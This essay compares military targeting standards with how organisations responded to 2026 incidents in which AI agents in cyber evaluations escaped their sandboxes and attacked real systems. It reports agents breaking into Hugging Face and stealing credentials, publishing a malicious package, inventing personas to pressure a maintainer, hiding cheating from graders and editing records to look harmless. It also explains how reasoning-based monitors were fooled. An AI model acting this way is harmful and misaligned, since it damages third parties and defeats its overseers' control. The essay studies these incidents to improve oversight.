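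Two of the unfinished tasks concern certainty. The DoD Office of Inspector General said that regional commands needed common standards for positive identification, especially since most had not carried out strikes recently. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence officers and operators use for levels of certainty. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed that finding. If the finding is right, a commander could still take an analyst's "likely" to mean something stronger. Military officials also warned that misidentifying targets harms readiness, because it wastes weapons and pulls staff from their usual duties to deal with the consequences.

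### How a standard loosens

In these cases, soldiers or officials often changed what they had to be certain about, but they rarely announced that less certainty was enough.

| Change | What the attacker no longer has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wider reading of "imminent" | That an attack is about to happen | The convoy in Uruzgan |
| Declaring a whole group hostile | That this person is a threat | The strikes on alleged drug boats |
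| Using behaviour in place of identity | Who the person is | Men digging beside a road |
| Moving approval down the chain of command | That someone outside the operation agrees | The country plans of 2017 |

**A wider reading of "imminent"** removes the chance to wait for better evidence. When the convoy in Uruzgan was 12 km from the American troops, they could have kept watching it at little risk. Because they treated the threat as immediate, they lost time in which someone might have passed on the report of children.

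Declaring a group hostile can be reasonable if its members wear uniforms. When they don't, the attacker has to decide who belongs, and a broad definition of membership can make a strict standard of certainty ineffective. For example, an official may be nearly certain that a man once carried supplies for a militia without knowing whether he is a fighter.

**Behaviour patterns** can loosen a standard or tighten it, depending on whether analysts know how often innocent people behave the same way. From 2008 the Central Intelligence Agency attacked unidentified men in Pakistan whose conduct matched that of militants, a practice known as signature strikes. *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (2025) argues that relying on such patterns in Afghanistan undermined the protection of civilians. Yet CNA credits the study of patterns of normal life, among other measures, with reducing mistakes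 there. A unit that had watched the ridge in Kunar for a few weeks might have learned that girls went there to cut grass.

Moving approval down the chain of command saves time, which matters to a platoon under fire, and the junior commander is sometimes better informed. In one of CNA's cases, American snipers shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch carrying what looked like a weapon, and the Afghan police beside them then recognised him as a local farmer. Asking the police first would have helped more than calling a general. A distant headquarters can add a person with no stake in the operation, but only if the doubtful evidence reaches that person. In Uruzgan, the analysts had seen the children and reported it to the drone crew, but the report was not passed on.

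## What defenders knew and did when AI agents attacked real systems in 2026

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked other people's computer systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and found more intrusions, these by its own agents. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its agents trying to add malicious code to a public software project.

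All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests. To find out how capable a model is, the tester tells it to break into practice systems and switches off safeguards that would normally stop it. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are more useful as records of the decisions staff made, because the organisations published what their staff saw and when they acted. Like most of the accident investigators, the organisations were reporting on their own side, although all three have involved METR, an independent evaluator, in reviewing the evidence.

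### OpenAI's first alerts

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. They left their test environment, reached the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face, where they thought the answers might be.

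The first alert that could have led to a pause came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when a security tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

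The staff had worked out whose agents these were and what they were doing. Their mistake was about what would happen next, as it was for the crew of the Stark, who knew that the approaching jet was Iraqi. Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's own may have reassured the staff, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack. Cheating was also common, and in July AISI reported finding it in all its own tests of cyber capability. But scanning the company's network was not part of the task, and pausing one test would have caused little disruption.

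Other staff had seen related signs in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and knocked it offline. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they knew about.

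OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message system, although the on-call staff had found it on 27 June. A pause on that date might not have prevented the break-in either, if OpenAI had restarted the tests without learning more. Pausing gives investigators time, but they have to find out what happened before anyone restarts the system.

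The company also lacked a good way to combine the warning signs. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School was surprised that OpenAI had only just announced monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). A cumulative record would have shown the internet access in May, the scanning in June and the takeover in July together.

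OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But as with the military accidents, nobody has published how many similar alerts the staff investigated and rightly dismissed that summer.

### Hugging Face removes an intruder it cannot name

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected them with a system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine security signals. Its engineers closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company has not given the exact date it contained the intrusion, but OpenAI's timeline shows the intrusion ending on 13 July.

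Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the model it used was "still not known". The company thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model without any. The agents in fact belonged to a well-known company that was trying to measure their abilities, so Hugging Face was wrong to assume that an attacker had chosen the model.

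Hugging Face did not need to know any of this to shut the agents out, but it would have needed to know it before striking back. The agents worked from short-lived machines and through other people's accounts, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that its models had accessed during the incident. If Hugging Face had attacked the machines the intrusion seemed to come from, it could have damaged another victim's systems while the agents kept running at OpenAI.

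Hugging Face's evidence included the name of one of OpenAI's servers. That was a good clue, but an intruder who had taken over the server would have left the same trace. Someone who saw only that name could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was a victim too.

### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI first approached the incident as a possible victim, contacting Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but they had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

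On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible.

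The matching credentials alone did not prove the connection, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them. But Hugging Face had also recorded the OpenAI server's name and the same outside account. These matches were stronger evidence than several alerts from similar detectors, because the two companies had collected their records separately before comparing them.

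The table sorts the main decisions by whether they depended more on what the agents were doing or on whose they were.

| Date | Decision | What the defender knew | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI lets the run continue | Its own test agents were scanning its network | Identity |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared service offline | Agents had gained administrator control of it | Conduct |
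| By about 13 July | Hugging Face removes the intruder | Someone was stealing credentials and running code on its servers | Conduct |
| 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs | Agents were breaking into its internal systems | Conduct |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents may be responsible | Evidence from the two investigations matched | Identity |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's whole family | Which model had driven the attack | Identity |

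The decisions based on conduct stopped harm that was already happening. The mistaken decision on 27 June was based on identity, but identity also allowed OpenAI to act against copies that nobody had caught misbehaving.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down every job that used the research model's family, whatever the job was doing, and encrypted the weights. This resembles status-based targeting, in which membership of a hostile force is enough to make someone a target. A mistake would have done far less harm than in war, because OpenAI kept the weights and could restart a model it had shut down unnecessarily.

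The shutdown had some of the same difficulties as a declaration of hostility. One was knowing who belonged to the group. On 29 July, six days after OpenAI thought it had finished the shutdown, it found another saved version of the model still running. There was also a threat from outside the group, since on 19 July a different internal model had used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access.

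Knowing which model is acting also tells defenders less about its behaviour than an army might hope to learn from an enemy uniform, because the same weights can be dangerous in one setting and much less so in another. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but OpenAI describes no similar shutdown of that model. In the company's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and tools of a commercial product.

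### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. The paged teams then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

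Under positive identification rules, doubt protects the target. OpenAI's rule reverses that burden of proof, so doubt leads to a pause. Admiral Crowe put the burden of proof on Iran Air 655 in much the same way. That standard was terrible for an airliner with 290 people aboard, but it is sensible for a computing job that can resume an hour later.

OpenAI gives no percentage for "conclusively", but the formula for the action threshold gives a rough idea of what the rule implies. If the teams must be 99% sure that the job is harmless, they should pause whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1%. That threshold is right if a missed threat would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, and the pause would prevent all of it. If they must be 99.9% sure, the ratio is 999. A break-in at another company could easily do a thousand times as much damage as an hour's delay to a test.

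The events of 19 July show what the rule might have changed. OpenAI's timeline is in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

If the rule had covered this alert, the teams would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notification had taken the full half-hour. Either deadline would have fallen well before the agents read the secrets.

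It is less clear what the rule would have required on 27 June. The alert that day correctly reported that agents were scanning the network, but the staff judged that this was not serious enough to stop the run. A strict reading of the rule would have required a pause, because nobody could show that the alert was false. But a responder could describe an accurate alert about expected behaviour as a false positive. The 30-minute limit may therefore matter less than the definitions OpenAI is writing of which behaviours must lead to escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

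Half an hour can also be too long. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded the file it used to attack Hugging Face, and by 05:04 it had stolen production credentials and shared them with other agents. Paged staff are allowed to end an experiment immediately. When an alert is about agents already on the internet, it would be safer to pause the experiment first and investigate afterwards.

The rule could also fail if there are too many alerts. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding had raised no alerts at the highest level by March, but the company has since extended monitoring to training and tests, where models take more forbidden shortcuts. A team that is woken every night may start dismissing alerts as false alarms out of habit, much as the operator on the Stark switched off a warning that sounded too often. OpenAI could check for this by having other people review a sample of the dismissed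 alerts.

OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its methods for finding such behaviour after studying this incident, and an attack that nobody has seen before is harder to detect.

### Safeguards that blocked the victim

After the intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse. It first tried leading commercial models that run on their providers' servers. To reconstruct the attack, it had to send them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

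Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. A smaller victim that lacked the hardware or expertise to run such a model could have lost much more time.

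A safeguard of this kind judges conduct from the content of a request, which works badly here because an investigator and an attacker may need to submit exactly the same code. To tell them apart, the provider has to know who is asking and whether they have permission. Unlike a soldier watching someone dig beside a road, a provider can ask its customers to identify themselves in advance.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which exempts customers from some restrictions on the basis of their identity. This helps during an attack only if the victim has already joined. An attacker who steals a trusted customer's account may also receive the exemption, and OpenAI's agents had just spent several days using other people's credentials.

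The incident also shows that the harm from a wrong decision can change quickly. Refusing a legitimate request does little harm to a curious student, but it may delay a company under attack by hours that it cannot spare. A provider that uses one threshold for both will probably block too many defenders or help too many attackers. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. It did not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

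### Anthropic stops its tests on a "may have"

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching old test records for signs that its own models had reached the internet. It found records in which Claude "may have" done so, and therefore stopped all its cyber tests that day. It confirmed three incidents the next day. The search covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

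Anthropic acted on weaker evidence than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June. It also had the advantage of knowing what had happened at Hugging Face, which made an intrusion seem more likely and potentially more harmful. Stopping the tests was still easy to justify, because it delayed some research and put nobody in danger.

The stop was very broad. The three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. All of them happened in test environments from one partner, a company called Irregular, where a misunderstanding had left internet access open, so future runs were not equally suspect. If they had been, stopping them all would have been worthwhile only if an intrusion did more than about 23,500 times as much harm as stopping one run. On the first day, Anthropic did not know that the problem was in Irregular's environments, so a short, general stop gave it time to find out which tests were dangerous.

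The stop came too late for the victims, as the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

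The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. When the models reached real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise, but they responded differently as evidence grew that the companies were real.

| Model | What it attacked | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, and continued in all four runs |
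| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software library, where it published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned that it was simulated and continued |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the company was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Further experiments showed that Mythos 5 in particular had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet.

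In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of the task. Similarly, people on the Vincennes who expected an attack misreported what their own displays showed.

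Misreading the evidence was only part of the problem. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real but treated the attack as authorized, and it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

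### Agents that disregard who the target is

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started checking the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

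At that point nobody knew whether the agent had thought the project was simulated. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, still described the evidence on this as mixed. The staff could stop the runs without knowing this because the agent's conduct justified it. They responded quickly, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

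AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and found 19 actions beyond the test's limits in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created several fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. Like Hugging Face, the maintainer could judge the code without establishing who had sent it, and rejecting a suspicious contribution does little harm even if the contribution proves to be harmless.

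AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving real people. In some runs, a badly written prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI later scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

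In October, AISI researchers tested whether better information about the maintainer would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from the point where the model was about to submit its code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers added facts to the model's summary showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

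After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But it continued to attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In the terms of the shooting experiments, the added facts improved the model's discrimination but barely changed its readiness to attack. Armies train soldiers to recognise civilians on the assumption that most soldiers will then hold fire, and these results give little reason to assume the same of Mythos 5. The results also suggest that questioning an agent is a poor way to predict what it will do. The explicit order worked much better than the added facts, although it failed 12% of the time in a small sample.

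Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

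The models often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Careless reasoning would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction too. The researchers think this one-sidedness supports an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. In many samples, the models attacked without considering harm.

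These experiments are limited because the maintainer was simulated. A model that said so was correct, and it might have behaved better with a real person. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 gave the same kind of argument while deceiving real people. AISI's researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has noticed the test.

Bad arguments can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 software package incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation is not an independent second source, and neither were sailors who repeated one another's reports. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did reliably catch the behaviour in its tests.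 At AISI, the alert came from network traffic, which looked suspicious whatever the agent had written about its purpose.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

News reports quickly described OpenAI's agents as rogue. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), used the word for AISI's case too. Some specialists object to the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what OpenAI asked by cheating.

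Good evidence supports part of this view. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. AISI likewise concluded that its agent deceived people in order to finish the exercise. The word "rogue" is misleading if readers take it to mean a machine that has turned against its makers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" in a narrower sense, for behaviour that goes far beyond what the developer intended. He told Stokel-Walker that breaking into somebody else's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the test. His definition fits the OpenAI case better. The company had asked its agents for working attacks on practice software, and they instead tried to steal the answers from a third party. OpenAI later found that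 training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts, which helps explain the behaviour but does not mean anyone authorised it.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic told the models to break into a target and set no limits on where they could look, which strengthens Woodward's point. But it had not authorised attacks on those companies, and a system that acts harmfully without authorisation is rogue AI as defined here. An agent can meet that definition regardless of who is to blame, even if a badly configured test caused its behaviour. AISI's agent also meets it, although its main attack failed, much as firing a missile is a hostile act even if the missile misses.

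The disagreement matters most for predicting what an agent will do after someone discovers it. An agent whose only goal is to finish a test might have no reason to hide from people or resist a pause. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its four incidents, and OpenAI found that its models had tried to hide their cheating from automated graders but seldom from people. But when someone publicly challenged the code that AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

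## Applying the military rules to a suspected rogue AI

An AI that might return under a new name is harder to stop than a boat, because destroying one copy may not end the threat. Researchers have begun to plan for AI systems that escape control, and American legislators have drafted emergency powers to shut them down. This work mainly covers what to do once everybody agrees that an AI is out of control, and much less how sure anyone should be before acting.

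### What the response plans require

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers monitoring, isolation and anything else that disrupts no more than one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions and cutting network links. Class 2 means switching off power grids and other critical infrastructure, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

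Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, the steps of noticing a problem and establishing what it is, and argues that a response should work even if both are going badly. That is reasonable for isolating one machine, but it can't hold for Class 2, where the plan requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that reaching such confidence may take time. The strictest requirement therefore applies where the evidence may be worst, since an AI capable of threatening humanity could also work to confuse investigators.

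The plan suggests that a response in each class becomes justified once an incident has done about as much harm as the response would cause. This rule is easy to explain, but it counts harm already done instead of harm the response could prevent. Suppose cutting off a region's internet would cost $10 billion. Cutting the links prevents nothing if a rogue AI has done $10 billion of damage and then stopped for good, but it is well worth it if the AI has done no damage yet and is about to do $100 billion. Gruetzemacher's other test for Class 2, that the threat must exceed the cost of the shutdown, is better because it concerns harm that the shutdown could still prevent. Unlike the action threshold, neither test allows for the chance that the threat isn't real.

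Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists control, from accidental ones, in which many systems interact faster than people can follow. Accidental incidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash and then reset, while adversarial ones call for deliberate steps that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Responders would have to tell the two apart early, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan does not explain how to do this.

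Its review of earlier work includes two 2025 plans from RAND, an American research organisation, and one from Apollo Research. The RAND plans concentrate on readiness, coordination and the institutions needed for a response. The Apollo plan is more specific and classifies incidents by type. Gruetzemacher mentions no standard of certainty in any of them, but each summary is only a sentence or two long and could easily have left one out.

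Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, studied three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world. The first is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which would damage electronics over a huge area. The second is shutting down the global internet. The third is releasing specialised AI tools, for instance to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer chose options that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide. He assumes that the rogue AI exists, so his study is of little help to an official who is still unsure whether there is one.

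According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if someone can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the hardware that the AI is running on as one of its emergency measures, and considers the shutdown itself fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. A soldier can usually see where an identified enemy truck is, but a defender may be certain that a rogue AI exists, and even know which model it is, without knowing where it is running.

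### Exercises in which nobody knew the attacker

RAND has also tested what officials might do before they know what they are facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

At the start of the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell the players who was behind it. At this point, the players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

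| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Conduct-based rules would not have resolved this, because they allow a defender to stop an attack in progress but don't help a government decide whom to confront afterwards.

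So the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They chose three "no-regret" options: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. None of these steps would start a war, but the name is too generous for isolating a data centre, which would needlessly disrupt its customers if the suspicion was wrong.

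Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action. This is understandable, since waiting would do more harm if another attack followed. But that uncertainty is not evidence of who carried out the last attack, and a government that fears another could easily act on weak attribution.

The exercises did not measure how much evidence players would demand, because the second briefing gave them the answer. If intelligence agencies had instead put the chance of a rogue AI at 40% and later at 70%, the players would have faced a more realistic decision.

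### What two American bills would require

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

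According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The second trigger is like a hostile act, since the harm must already have happened. Loss of control is much broader. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that it means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that would include an agent following a criminal's orders, even though such an agent is a person's tool and not a rogue AI.

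In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

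This is closer to hostile intent, because the government could act before any harm occurred. It is also harder to satisfy. The Hugging Face break-in would seem to meet the Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control trigger, since OpenAI never intended it, but a lawyer would have struggled to argue that it posed an imminent risk to more than 50 lives.

The draft's figures specify how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. A judge can be sure that a risk exists without thinking the harm will probably happen. For example, a model with a 1 in 100 chance of helping to release a deadly virus next week creates a very serious risk, even though probably nobody would die. Whether "imminent risk" includes such a case could matter more than the dollar amount. The phrase "near certainty" in drone policy was similarly ambiguous.

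Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would also have to petition a federal court to block a model, presenting its own detailed case separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. In the threshold calculation, this means the judge must count the harm from a wrong strike but need not count the harm from a missed threat. Anthropic could reply that the draft already accounts for the latter by requiring a risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. That only partly answers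 the objection, because a risk to 51 people and a risk to 5 million both meet the minimum, and they should not weigh equally against a developer's losses.

Safety advocates said Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes. Hashim adds that these changes concerned the wording that would override state laws.

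A court hearing gives the accused a chance to answer, which the target of an air strike never gets, but it takes time. Under the draft, even an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The draft is better suited to deciding whether a company may release a model than to stopping an agent during a break-in, and the operator can stop the agent without asking anyone.

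Any emergency power also depends on someone recognising the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of proposals that California and Congress put forward in November. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would pull a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

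### A ladder of responses

The table arranges the possible responses from the least to the most destructive, each with the military standard that seems closest to it.

| Response | Who bears the cost of an error | Whether anyone can undo it | Closest military standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The operator's staff, and users who lose some privacy | Mostly | Tracking an unknown aircraft, which needs no evidence of hostility |
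| Pause | The operator and its customers | Usually, though missed deadlines stay missed | Challenging an aircraft or stopping a boat, for which suspicion is enough |
| Revoke access | The operator, and anyone who shares the accounts or machines | Usually, after issuing new credentials | A limited response to hostile intent, lasting only as long as the threat |
| Delete | The operator, which loses work, evidence and perhaps the model | Only from a backup | Positive identification |
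| Disable other people's infrastructure | The owners and their customers, often in another country | The machines may recover, but some harm from the outage will remain | Positive identification, checks for bystanders, and temporary and minimal effects on systems in between |
| Attack physically | People in or near the building, everyone who relies on it, and many more if war follows | No | Near certainty about both the target and bystanders, with approval from the head of government |

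The military standards are strictest where a mistake kills people, and the same reasoning supports asking for more evidence higher up the ladder. A staffed data centre could hardly meet the last row's standard for bystanders unless everyone had left the building.

Operators and governments striking abroad have opposite incentives when deciding whether to act against a suspected rogue AI. An operator that pauses or deletes its own agent by mistake bears most of the loss itself, while a missed threat may harm outsiders, so it is likely to wait too long. A government that disables servers abroad by mistake mainly harms people in another country. Its own citizens benefit from a correct strike but suffer little directly from a wrong one, unless the other country retaliates. Rules therefore need to push operators towards acting and hold governments back from striking abroad.

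Armies face only part of this problem, because a soldier who waits too long may die and so has a strong incentive to act in time. An engineer who lets a suspicious test continue has less incentive to intervene, since the worst the engineer risks is an embarrassing report.

### One suspicious transfer

In a hypothetical case, a drug company rents machines from a cloud company, and an AI agent runs chemistry simulations on them using a model that the drug company has customised. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent's account starts sending 900 gigabytes of encrypted data, about the size of the model's weights, to three newly rented machines abroad. An engineer may have scheduled a move to a new supplier, a thief may have stolen the account, or the agent may be copying itself.

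This evidence is enough for **monitoring**. The cloud company can check what else the account has done and record how much data has gone to each destination, though it can't read the encrypted data.

The cloud company phones the customer, and nobody answers. An unanswered call at 2 a.m. on a Saturday is weak evidence, as Iran Air 655's radio silence was. But the data is still moving, and pausing the agent and the transfer would at worst spoil a weekend's work. The company pauses both, but one of the machines abroad has already received everything.

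The records then show that at 1:40 a.m. someone used an administrator's password to create a new account. This looks like unauthorised access whether a thief or the agent did it, so the cloud company can **revoke** the new account without knowing who did it. Revoking all the customer's accounts would be riskier, because one of them runs a database that doctors use in a drug trial.

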